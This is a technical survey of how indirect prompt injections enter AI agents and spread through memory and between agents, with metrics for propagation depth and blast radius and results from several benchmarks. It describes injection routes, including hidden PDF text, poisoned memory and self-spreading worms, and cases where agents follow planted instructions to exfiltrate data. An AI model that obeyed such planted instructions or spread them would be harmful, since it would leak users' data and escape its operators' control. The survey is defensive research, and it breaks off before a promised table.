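# Measuring how one compromised input spreads through an AI agent's steps, memory and contacts

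## How an injected instruction enters an agent and stays there

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or an email client and reading the results until it finishes a task. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, who can plant an instruction in a web page, a shared file or an email. The agent may carry out that instruction as though its user had asked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent may also save the instruction, act on it days later or pass it to other agents, as a computer worm spreads between machines. Since 2023 researchers have studied how to measure that spread and which system designs contain it.

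### The agent loop

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on a defence against injection, set the loop out formally. A user gives the agent a task T. At the start of step t the model receives a context H_t, made up of the task and everything that has happened so far:

H_t = (T, A_1, …, A_{t−1}, O_1, …, O_{t−1})

The A's are the agent's past actions and the O's are observations, meaning what the tools returned. From this context the model produces its next action, usually a tool call with its arguments, such as sending an email with a given address and text. The software around the model runs the call, appends the result to the history and starts the next step with the longer context. The run stops when the model's output contains no tool call. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of what it read, wrote and did.

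The model has no memory between steps, so the software sends it the history again each time. A page that the agent fetched at step 2 is still part of the input at step 3 and, unless the software trims old material, at step 40. A planted instruction therefore has to get in only once. A model that ignores the instruction at one step reads it again at the next.

### Why planted text can act as an instruction

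Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a language model processes the operator's commands, the user's email and a retrieved document as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models work on), and that nothing in the architecture separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. A mail program, by contrast, displays the text of an email without treating it as instructions.

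Developers try to supply the missing boundary through training. They tag each piece of text with its role and teach the model to rank the operator's system prompt above the user's messages, and those above tool results. Under this "instruction hierarchy", the agent should use a web page as information but never follow instructions in it. Two recent studies give reasons to doubt how well this works.

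In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role tags affect the internal activations of four models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag a passage had carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put users' messages from real conversations inside tool tags, roughly as if a command were hidden in a web page. The classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text, depending on the model, so the way the text sounded outweighed the tag.

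A further experiment linked this to behaviour. An agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send out a secret file. The command stayed the same, but its framing varied across 212 templates. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended action) was 2% in the group where the command registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most. This is weaker evidence than a clean causal test, because framings can also differ in persuasiveness. However, the score for how strongly the command registered as user text still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each framing declared.

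An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted one another, such as different ways of capitalising the same field name, and varied only how each instruction arrived. When two contradictory instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that advantage shrank and often reversed. The Qwen 3 models followed an operator's policy at the top of the system message, where the hierarchy ought to protect it best, in only 6 to 17% of its conflicts with later lines. The Qwen 3.5 models followed it in 12 to 42%, and two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to respect the hierarchy, followed it in 63% and 76%.

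None of those instructions was an attack, so the figures describe how models settle a disagreement and should not be used as injection rates. At most 2.9% of the replies to two-way conflicts flagged the disagreement or hedged. This bears directly on spread, because if a model follows a planted instruction without mentioning the conflict, the user gets no hint that there was one.

The gpt-oss result shows that training can teach a model to partly rank instructions by authority, and the newest models resist most injected text. The Decoder reported in 2026 that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the browser failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. Schneier and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that a model gives an instruction buried in a document the same authority as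 a system command. Still, the architecture does not guarantee that a model will resist every injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and an agent that reads thousands of pages has many chances to fail even if its failure rate is small.

### Where the idea came from, and the ways in

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. People already knew that a user could type something that made a chatbot drop its instructions. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent and the attacker writes something the model will look up. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* now defines the attack in much the same way, with a third party, neither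 the user nor the AI, putting malicious instructions into the conversation.

Their list of entry points still applies. To attack through retrieval, the attacker plants text in a public page, a code repository or a document collection and waits for a search to retrieve it. Search-engine tricks can make this more likely. Email is more direct, since the attacker picks the recipient.

An agent receives almost everything from outside as a tool result, whether the tool fetches a page, queries a database or extracts text from a PDF. That result may differ from what a person would see. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tested PDFs with text planted in tiny white type. A human reader sees a blank margin, but the parser extracts the planted text and passes it to the model with the rest of the document.

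Many agents keep persistent memory, which is text they save in one session and read again in later ones. If an agent saves an injected instruction, the note becomes a carrier, a stored object that holds the injected content until some agent reads it again. By then the poisoned page may no longer exist. The content may also return in a more trusted role than it first had. In the benchmark that Laddha and colleagues built, a tool result arrives under the tool role, but a saved note arrives as a user message with its own label.

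### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only some of the content that the agent will read. He et al. rule out any change to the user's input, the system prompt or the model's weights, and Wang also rules out access to the software that runs the agent. Such an attacker can inject an instruction by editing a page, without logging in to anything.

Within those limits, attackers vary in what they know. He et al. describe two types. A realistic attacker knows neither the user's task nor the defences, so must write text that might work against any of them. An adaptive attacker knows both, watches the agent's responses and keeps revising the text. Adaptive attackers are rare in practice but useful for stress testing. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which type of attacker was used.

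They also group attacks by the tools required. Some attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, such as a money-transfer tool during a summarising job, and a system can block those by withholding the tool. Others use only the tools the task already needs, but change the contents or the recipient. These are harder to stop, because an agent asked to send an email can't do so without the email tool.

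Suppose a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, and an attacker adds an item. An agent that carries out the item has done what its user asked. The definition used by He and colleagues excludes such cases because the user let the file's contents determine the task. It does include cases where the user consults a webpage only to choose between two recipients, and text on that page gets the agent to write to a third.

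### A worked example

This example adapts a two-agent test scenario from Wang. A user wants a web page summarized and the summary sent to a supervisor. Agent A fetches the page, which contains a planted instruction to send the summary to an outside address. Agent A writes a summary to a memory store shared with agent B. Agent B reads the summary and sends two emails, one to the supervisor and one to the attacker.

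The user's task has succeeded. The supervisor has the report, and anyone who checks only whether it arrived will find nothing wrong.

Wang names four stages in such a chain. The instruction is exposed when it enters agent A's context, persisted when agent A writes it to memory, relayed when agent B reads it there, and executed when the email is sent. Something could stop the instruction at each stage.

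Before agent A reads the page, a filter can scan the text for suspicious instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is sceptical of relying on this, because effective attacks now resemble ordinary business correspondence. Detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. If the filter misses the injected instruction, the model may still ignore it because of its training in the instruction hierarchy, though it is uncertain how much that training helps.

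Agent A's summary can stop the planted line next, even if nobody designed it as a defence. If the summary leaves out the line along with the page's menus and adverts, agent B receives a note without it. In Wang's tests, some models dropped the line every time and others kept it every time. The memory store can also check whatever an agent tries to write, but this check doesn't catch a record that an attacker has placed in the store by another route.

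Agent B has less information than agent A had for judging the planted line. Agent A's context showed that the text came from a web page, but agent B sees it in another agent's note, alongside legitimate findings. Agent B may still decline to act on the line. But unless the store records each note's author and source, as Wang recommends, agent B has little besides the wording to judge by.

OpenAI describes an attack as needing both a source (outside content that can influence the system) and a sink (an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). A check at the sink, which here is the email, can test whether the information should go to that address without settling the harder question of whether some paragraph was malicious. ChatGPT has a check of this kind. When the system detects that information from a conversation is about to reach a third party, it either shows the user the information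 and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. In the example, this would keep the report from the attacker, but the planted line would remain in the memory store for the next agent to read.

### Three scales of spread

The smallest scale is a single run. The planted line moves from a tool result into the context, and from there into the agent's actions, perhaps several steps later. If the agent saves nothing and sends nothing, the line disappears when the software discards the context.

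Memory carries an injected instruction from one session to the next. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a chat application that had a simple store for notes. The injected text led the model to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then began following the attacker's instruction again. In the worked example, the same thing happens if agent B runs a week after agent A, even if someone deletes the web page in the meantime.

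An injected instruction can pass between agents through anything one writes and another reads, such as shared memory, a document or a message. Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated this with an email assistant that read a poisoned message, looked through the user's address book and forwarded the injection to other people, whose own assistants might then read it. An instruction can persist indefinitely in one agent's memory, but the number of agents carrying it grows only when agents read one another's output. Both demonstrations used mock applications with prepared content. They showed that such spread was possible but did not measure its rate.

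Security writers sometimes conflate these scales. Schneier and colleagues use "lateral movement" both for an assistant that opens a video-call application on its own user's behalf and for a message that infects other people's email assistants. The first involves one agent misusing one more tool, while the second creates new infected agents that can each infect others, so a count that combined them would be hard to interpret.

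They advise assuming that injected text will get in and breaking the chain at some later point. Following this advice requires measuring more than the final success rate. If agent A's summary drops the planted line, the attack ends early and the memory store stays clean. If the line reaches agent B and a check blocks the email, the attacker still receives nothing, but every other agent that uses the store may have read the instruction. The final success rate is zero in both runs, so telling them apart requires measuring how far the instruction gets before something stops it (its propagation depth) and how much it touches (its blast radius).

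## What propagation depth and blast radius mean, and how they are calculated

Researchers count propagation depth in stages inside one system and in hops between agents. Blast radius has several definitions, which can give quite different numbers for the same attack.

Most of these measures begin with a count of infected agents, so they depend on how "infected" is defined. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of personal assistants connected only by the documents their users share, uses two definitions. An assistant is goal-infected if its memory holds the attacker's goal, such as a false belief about the user. It is fully infected if its memory also holds enough of the instructions for passing that goal on.

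*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on the agent framework OpenClaw, uses a stricter test. The attack must write itself into the agent's configuration file, run when the agent restarts and get the agent to send it to others. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses behaviour instead, counting an agent as infected in a round of conversation if it asks the attacker's harmful question or gives the attacker's chosen answer. An agent with a dormant instruction in its memory would therefore be goal-infected in the first study and healthy in the third.

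### Stages inside one system

The simplest measure of depth is the furthest of Wang's four stages (exposed, persisted, relayed and executed) that the instruction reaches. With the stages numbered 1 to 4, D is the number of the furthest stage reached in a run, or 0 if no agent reads the planted text. Pr(D ≥ s) is the share of runs that reach stage s or a later one.

Suppose an agent reads a planted line in 100 runs and saves it to memory in 60. A second agent reads the saved line in 30 of those runs and acts on it in 10. The attack success rate is 10%. The stage counts show where the other 90 runs failed: the first agent did not save the line in 40, the second agent did not read it in 30, and the second agent read it but did not act on it in 20. Someone responsible for the memory store would care more about the 60 saves than the 10 actions.

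This measure assumes that the stages come in a fixed order, which isn't always true. An agent that refuses to run the attacker's command may still pass the attack on, so Zhang and colleagues recorded separately whether an attack persisted, executed and propagated. With the model Kimi-K2.5, the attack executed in 48% of trials and propagated in 55%, but it persisted, executed and propagated in only 40%. The final success rate leaves out some agents that spread the attack without carrying out its command, so each stage needs its own figure where this can happen.

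### Hops between agents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* counts an infection straight from the original poisoned document as hop 1. If that assistant writes a document that infects another, the chain has reached hop 2, and so on. Write H for the deepest hop in a run, with H = 0 if the poisoned document infects nobody. Hop survival is the probability that a run gets at least as far as hop h:

S(h) = Pr(H ≥ h)

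If 40 of 50 runs infect at least one assistant and 28 reach a second hop, S(1) is 0.80 and S(2) is 0.56.

*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "chain length" L, the number of hops from the first compromised agent to the furthest one affected. L excludes the hop that compromised the first agent, so it equals H − 1.

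A list of survival figures is awkward to compare across models, and a single number can summarise it if each hop is about as likely to lead to another as the one before. Call that probability p. Then:

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

The number of surviving chains halves every log(1/2) / log p hops. The study estimates p at 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, which means halving about every two hops and every four hops, respectively. Ten hops after the first, about 3% of the chains would survive at 0.71 and 17% at 0.84.

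Holding p constant is a simplifying assumption. It could fall along a chain as agents paraphrase the instruction and lose parts of it, or rise as more agents carry it and the chain has more ways to continue. Extending the curve beyond the deepest observed hop is therefore a guess.

p is the chance that a run reaches the next hop, not the chance that one agent infects another. A run reaches the next hop if any agent at the current hop infects another agent. If an infected agent meets five others and has a 20% chance of infecting each, the chance that it infects at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. So p can be high even when each contact is fairly safe.

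### Chains that end because the experiment did

A simulation has a limited number of agents and time steps. If a chain has reached hop 3 when the simulation ends, its true depth is at least 3, but the exact depth is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial closes while some patients are still alive, because they don't know how much longer those patients will live.

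*Share-Borne AI Virus* counts a run as censored if every agent is infected by the end, or if the run ends within three time steps of the chain reaching its deepest hop. 90% of the gaps between one hop and the next were no longer than three steps, so a chain that has gone longer without a new hop has probably stopped. Changing the window to two or four steps moved the estimates of p by at most 0.04.

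The study then corrects the survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for the same purpose. For each hop j, let n_j be the number of runs that reached it and d_j the number that genuinely stopped there. The corrected curve multiplies together the shares that did not stop:

Ŝ(h) = Ŝ(1) × (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_(h−1)/n_(h−1))

In an example with ten runs, all reach hop 1. Two stop there, the end of the simulation cuts off two more, and six reach hop 2. Of those six, three stop and three reach hop 3, where the simulation ends. The raw figures are S(2) = 60% and S(3) = 30%. Corrected for the runs cut off early, they are 1 − 2/10 = 80% for hop 2 and 80% × (1 − 3/6) = 40% for hop 3.

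This version of the correction slightly overestimates the share of runs that reach hop 2. It keeps the two runs cut off at hop 1 in the denominator of ten but doesn't count them as stops, which in effect assumes that both would have reached hop 2. Leaving them out gives six of eight, or 75%. The study's estimate of p avoids this problem by dividing the number of hops made after the first by that number plus the number of genuine stops, which here gives 9/14, or 0.64.

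Correcting for censoring cannot make up for missing observations. In the runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 of 69 chains were censored, so the estimate of how that model's chains die out is based on the four that did. The method also assumes that censored chains would have continued at the same rate as the others. If a chain ended because it had infected everyone, the corrected figure describes a larger population than the one in the experiment, so a company with eight assistants may care more about the raw curve.

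### Infected now, or ever infected

Ma and colleagues use two rates to measure how many agents are infected, which depth does not measure. The current infection rate is the share of agents infected in a given round, and the cumulative rate is the share infected at least once up to that round. If three of ten agents are infected at first, and then two recover while two others become infected, the current rate stays at 30% but the cumulative rate rises to 50%. The cumulative rate cannot fall, so it can't show whether a clean-up worked.

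Their agents chat in random pairs, one asking and one answering, and the asker passes on an image that may carry the attack. Let a be the chance that an infected asker infects a healthy partner, and b the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. If a share r of the agents is infected now, the expected share in the next round is:

r + ½ × a × r × (1 − r) − b × r

The equation includes a factor of one half because an agent asks the questions in only half of its chats on average. While nearly all agents are healthy, 1 − r is close to one, so the infection grows if a is more than twice b.

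Above this threshold, an infection that starts small levels off at a share of 1 − 2b/a of agents by Ma and colleagues' equation, although they write that the infection rate keeps rising. It levels off because infected agents increasingly meet others who already have the infection. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the share is 75%.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise growth with the reproduction number R, the average number of others that one infected individual infects. Sharma and colleagues define the same quantity for agents and call it the amplification factor. If an infected agent has k contacts and infects each with probability q, then:

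R = k × q

An outbreak tends to grow when R is above one, that is, when k is greater than 1/q. Growth requires more than two contacts at q = 0.5 and more than ten at q = 0.1. Making a model ten times harder to infect therefore achieves little if its users connect it to ten times as many others.

R depends on all the contacts an agent has while it is infected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) breaks R into five factors: the rate of contact, how long an infected agent stays active, and the chances that the attack arrives, works on the recipient and persists there. Each factor corresponds to a defence. For example, isolating messages lowers the contact rate, and faster detection shortens the active period.

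To measure R in an experiment, researchers have to decide which agent infected which. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes each infection to the last document the agent read beforehand that was either one of the original poisoned documents or came from an infected agent. R also depends on which part of the outbreak is measured. Each infected agent has at most one source, so over a whole outbreak, infected agents can't average more than one further infection each. If three poisoned documents infect three agents directly and the outbreak ends with 30 infected, those 30 have caused 27 infections, or 0.9 each. That average would suggest that the attack was dying out all along. The study therefore calculates R separately for agents infected early, while most others are still healthy, and finds values of 1.3 to 2.1.

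### How an average can mislead

A single R can hide differences between agents. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented values for two kinds of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files, while more isolated ones only use some of what the networked agents produce. The table gives these values, which are the average number of new agents of each kind that one carrier infects before someone removes it.

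| Carrier | Networked agents infected | Isolated agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each kind of agent looks safe when tested alone. A hundred infected networked agents would infect 75 more networked agents, those would infect 56, and the infection would fade. It would also fade among isolated agents, where each infected agent infects an average of 0.45 others.

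Together they sustain an outbreak. A hundred networked carriers infect 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, 115 in all. Those infect 78 networked and 48 isolated agents, 126 in all, and the next generation is 138. Growth settles at about 9% per generation. Mathematically, the growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix:

(1.20 + √0.97) / 2 = 1.092

The infection survives by passing from networked agents to isolated ones and back. When both within-group figures are below one, the outbreak grows only if the product of the two cross-infection figures exceeds the product of the amounts by which the within-group figures fall short of one. Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. Halving either cross-infection figure would reduce the first product to 0.11 and end the outbreak, even if the within-group figures stayed the same.

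The calculation assumes that healthy agents are plentiful and that carriers act independently, so it describes only the early phase. The two kinds of agent infect 1.15 and 1.00 others in total, so neither infects fewer than one, and an analyst who added up each row would have seen the danger.

An average over the whole fleet can also be misleading. Suppose a tenth of the agents each infect three others within that tenth, and the rest infect none. The average is 0.3 infections per agent, yet the infection will spread rapidly through that tenth.

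### Four meanings of blast radius

Sharma and colleagues define blast radius as the number of distinct agents that one injected exploit compromises, including the first. They assume that the attacker picks the entry point and exploit that maximize this number, so it measures the worst case.

The share of agents infected is the count divided by the number of agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports this share separately for goal infection and full infection. It also reports the share of documents infected, which matters because a poisoned document can infect a new reader after someone has cleaned its author's memory. The denominator for documents leaves out private files and any document that the study's automated judge did not examine, so 50% does not mean that half of all the files in the system are infected.

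These measures describe what an attack did. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines blast radius by what a compromised agent would be allowed to do. Every resource, such as a database or a payment service, has a blast value between 0 and 1 that the operator assigns in advance. Every agent has permissions and a budget, and uses up the budget as it acts. Its maximal blast radius is the set of resources that it has permission to use and whose blast value fits within its remaining budget:

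BR_max = {permitted resources r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling − amount already used}

Say an agent may use a calendar valued at 0.1, a document store at 0.45 and a payment service at 0.9. Its ceiling is 0.8 and it has used 0.3, leaving 0.5. The calendar and the document store are in the set because each is valued below 0.5, and the payment service is not. The agent could not use both tools in the set, because their values add up to 0.55, so the set is an upper limit on the damage. Muruaga proves that this set cannot grow when one agent delegates work to another, if the delegate inherits narrower permissions and the remaining budget.

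The two approaches can rank the same incidents in opposite order. One infected agent in a hundred is a blast radius of 1% by headcount. But if that agent can reach the payroll system, Muruaga's measure would rank it well above fifty infected agents that can only read a lunch menu. The measure depends on sensible blast values, which the operator has to choose.

A fourth version comes from network security. In *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) estimate the share of a company's machines that an intruder would compromise, averaged over every machine where the intrusion might start. Both work for ColorTokens, a security company, and they developed the measure for ransomware, but the idea carries over to agents.

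### A three-agent chain

Suppose agent A passes its output to B, and B passes its own to C. An infected A infects B with probability 0.9, and an infected B infects C with probability 0.5. No agent passes output back to an earlier one.

If the attack starts at A, A is certainly infected, B is infected with probability 0.9, and C with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected number of infected agents is 2.35 out of three, or 78%. An attack that starts at B reaches 1.5 agents on average, and one that starts at C reaches only C. Averaged over the three starting points, the expected reach is (2.35 + 1.5 + 1) / 9, or 54% of the agents.

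Both percentages are correct. The 78% applies if A is the only agent that reads outside material, and the 54% applies if an attack is equally likely to start at any agent. Readers need to know the starting point to interpret a reported blast radius.

The chain also shows that depth and blast radius don't always change together. If the two probabilities are swapped so that the lower one comes first, the chance of reaching C is still 45%, but the expected reach from A falls from 78% to 65% because B is now infected only half the time. A defence near the entry point therefore reduces the blast radius more than the same defence further along, since it protects everything behind it.

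Tyagi and Murugesan's own formula gives higher figures, 83% from A and 61% on average with a limit of two hops, because they treat the first hop as certain. Their formula also wrongly increases C's probability of infection from 50% to 75% when the limit is raised to three hops, even though this chain has no three-hop route. This happens because their update combines the route from A to C with itself, as if the intruder had made a second attempt.

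They also assume that separate routes to the same target succeed or fail independently. If two routes each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is then 75%. But if both routes run through copies of the same model reading the same text, they may well succeed or fail together, and the true figure could be close to 50%. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge this problem and suggest using the best single route as a lower bound.

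### A projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these quantities to estimate how their attack would spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number the project reported as active in April 2026. They assume each agent has five contacts per "interaction cycle". With the model Minimax-M2.5, 84% of their test attacks succeeded, so an infected agent among healthy ones would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle. They label this R0, the usual symbol for the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak.

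Infected agents recover with probability γ per cycle, for instance because an operator resets the configuration, and can then catch the infection again. Zhang and colleagues convert infection and recovery into continuous rates:

β_c = ln(1 + 4.2) = 1.65 and γ_c = −ln(1 − γ)

New infections and recoveries balance when the number of infected agents reaches:

I* = 40,000 × (1 − γ_c / β_c)

At a recovery rate of 5% per cycle, γ_c is 0.051 and the infection settles at 97% of agents, or about 38,800. At a recovery rate of 50%, it settles at 58%, or about 23,200. For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models tested, the corresponding shares are 95% and 37%.

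The label R0 is misleading here because 4.2 is the number of new infections per cycle, not over the whole life of an infection. At 5% recovery, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. Whether the outbreak grows depends on the ratio β_c / γ_c, which Zhang and colleagues put at 21 to 32 across the models at 5% recovery. At 50% recovery, the ratio is 1.6 to 2.4.

They conclude that cleaning up more often cannot by itself prevent an ecosystem-wide compromise, but their formula doesn't support a claim that strong. In the formula, the infection dies out once γ_c exceeds β_c, which requires a recovery rate above 81% per cycle for Minimax-M2.5 and above 67% for Kimi-K2.5. Whether operators could achieve this depends on the length of a cycle, which the model doesn't specify. Finding and cleaning four in five infected agents would be close to impossible every hour but might be feasible every month.

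The 84% figure could be too high or too low. It counts success after up to three attempts, and the first attempt worked in only 62% of trials, which would give 3.1 new infections per cycle. But it also counts only trials in which the attacker's command ran, which spreading does not require. The attack propagated in 95% of trials, which would give 4.75 new infections per cycle. At 5% recovery, the choice of rate makes little difference because the infection settles at 96 or 97% of agents either way.

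The assumptions about contact matter far more. In the model, every agent is equally likely to contact every other, so an infected agent keeps reaching healthy ones until few remain. Real agents mostly deal with the same few others. If the 40,000 agents were divided into closed teams of six, each would still have five contacts and the success rate would still be 84%, so the calculation would still give 4.2. But an outbreak starting from one agent would infect at most six agents instead of 38,800.

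Real networks lie between these extremes. Their clusters slow an infection, but a widely read agent or a popular shared channel can carry it from one cluster to the next. Zhang and colleagues vary the number of contacts but keep the equal mixing throughout. With one contact per cycle and 50% recovery, the infection dies out. In the 30-agent simulations from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants interacted only through scheduled documents, and infections grew at a roughly steady pace instead of multiplying each step.

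Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower than in their test system because real channels are busier, people may notice odd requests to change a configuration, and some operators use stricter settings than the defaults. In their model, every cleaned agent also becomes as vulnerable as it was before. An operator who removes an infection might well change the setting that let it in, and if enough operators did, the infection would run out of vulnerable agents instead of settling at a steady level.

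## Experiments inside one run: final success rates and stage-by-stage tracking

Projections like the one for 40,000 agents need a success rate, which comes from controlled experiments. In most of these experiments, researchers plant one instruction, let one agent run to the end, and check whether the attacker got the intended result. A few also record how far the instruction got before it stopped spreading.

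### What the standard benchmarks count

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test environment that many later studies reuse. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, whose contents change as the agent acts. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives the number of test cases:

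40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

Each attacker goal comes with a short program that inspects the environment after the run, for example to check whether money was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to having a language model judge the outcome, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate.

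In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because a weak model that falls for an injection often can't carry it out. AgentDojo now has over 900 pairings of user tasks and attacker goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It also runs each attacker goal as an ordinary user request to test whether the agent can achieve it.

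*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) starts its test later in the run, when the agent has already called a tool and has the poisoned result in its context. The test measures only what the agent does next. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions tell the agent to do direct harm, such as unlocking a door, and these attacks succeed if the agent's next action is the harmful one. The other 32 tell it to steal data, and these succeed if the agent fetches the data and then sends it to the attacker.

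Scoring the two steps separately gave an early indication of where models stop. GPT-4 fetched the data in 33% of these cases and, once it had the data, sent it on 98% of the time. Claude 2 fetched the data in 27% of cases but then sent it only 58% of the time. The models differed mainly at the second step, which the combined rates of 32% for GPT-4 and 15% for Claude 2 don't show. Zhan and colleagues left out replies that made no sense, because a garbled reply doesn't show that the model resisted the attack.

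*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of attacks to include poisoned memory and tampered prompts, and tested 13 models in ten scenarios. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses all of the attacker's tools. The highest average success rate was 84.30%, but this is not a rate for text planted in web pages, because the benchmark includes attacks that alter the user's prompt or the system prompt and lets attackers add their own tools to the agent's toolkit.

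In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on whole tasks because they thought earlier tests used unrealistic scenarios, gave the attacker too much power or examined isolated steps. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which the researchers call "security by incompetence". This protection should shrink as agents improve. In a later benchmark, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

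### How newer models score

Newer models resist the standard attacks much better. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on AgentDojo, with three attempts per case. They also wrote their own attacks, in which the malicious request is close to what the user wanted. If the user wants a recurring payment of 50, a standard attack might be an instruction to change the account password, while one of theirs is an instruction to pay 51 or use a different start date. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

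| Model | Standard attacks | Close to the task but incorrect | Close to the task but harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A standard attack counts only if AgentDojo's own program finds the goal achieved, whereas one of the new attacks usually counts as soon as the agent makes the matching tool call. But the gap also appears in document-based tasks, where the same model judge scored both kinds. In those tasks, the standard attacks succeeded in 0.3 to 15.5% of cases across models, and the attacks asking for an incorrect answer succeeded in 9.6 to 51.3%. For Meta-SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically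 to resist injection, the rates were 3.2% and 36.7%. Low scores on the standard attacks therefore show that models have learned to reject instructions that obviously abandon the task, but are weaker evidence that they resist instructions that blend in with it.

Measured success rates also depend on how runs are judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. By the judge's count, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, more than either its successor GPT-5.4 (12.6%) or the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was also compromised in 8.4% of runs, but the attacks still disrupted its work, reducing its success at the users' own tasks from 75.0% to 52.6%.

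### What a zero can mean

As in the earlier two-agent example, an attack success rate of zero can mean that the first agent dropped the instruction, or that the instruction stayed in memory but something stopped the final action. It can also mean that the agent never read the planted text, or that it tried to follow the instruction and failed, as many web agents did in WASP.

Wang's *Kill-Chain Canaries* contains examples of three of these. In the tests with poisoned PDFs, GPT-5-mini scored zero because it didn't open the file in any of its 18 runs. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, one writing to shared memory and one reading from it, scored zero because the writer never saved the instruction. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini also scored zero when the planted text was visible on the page, even though the writer saved the instruction and the reader read it every time.

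Wang then replaced the second GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek, and the attack succeeded in all three runs. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the instruction was in memory even when the earlier attacks failed, and that the outcome depended on which model read it.

*Bad Memory* (2026) describes a similar case involving one agent and its own files. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted a planted rule in one of its files and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it. The rule was still there in later sessions. A test that measured only the agent's actions would have recorded complete success for the defence.

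### Following a marker through the stages

To tell such cases apart, Wang puts a canary in every injection. The canary is a unique string, a fixed prefix plus eight hexadecimal characters, that would not appear in ordinary text. At each step, a logger searches for it in every tool result and every argument the agent passes to a tool. Where the canary appears shows how far the injection got through the four stages (exposed, persisted, relayed and executed). The injection counts as executed if the canary appears in an outgoing call such as an email.

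Wang applied this to five models in 950 runs. The first 764 runs used text, and 428 of those were attacks on undefended agents. The other text runs were attacks on defended agents and clean runs for comparison. Later runs added other formats, mainly PDFs. The table shows how often the marker reached an outgoing call in the undefended text runs.

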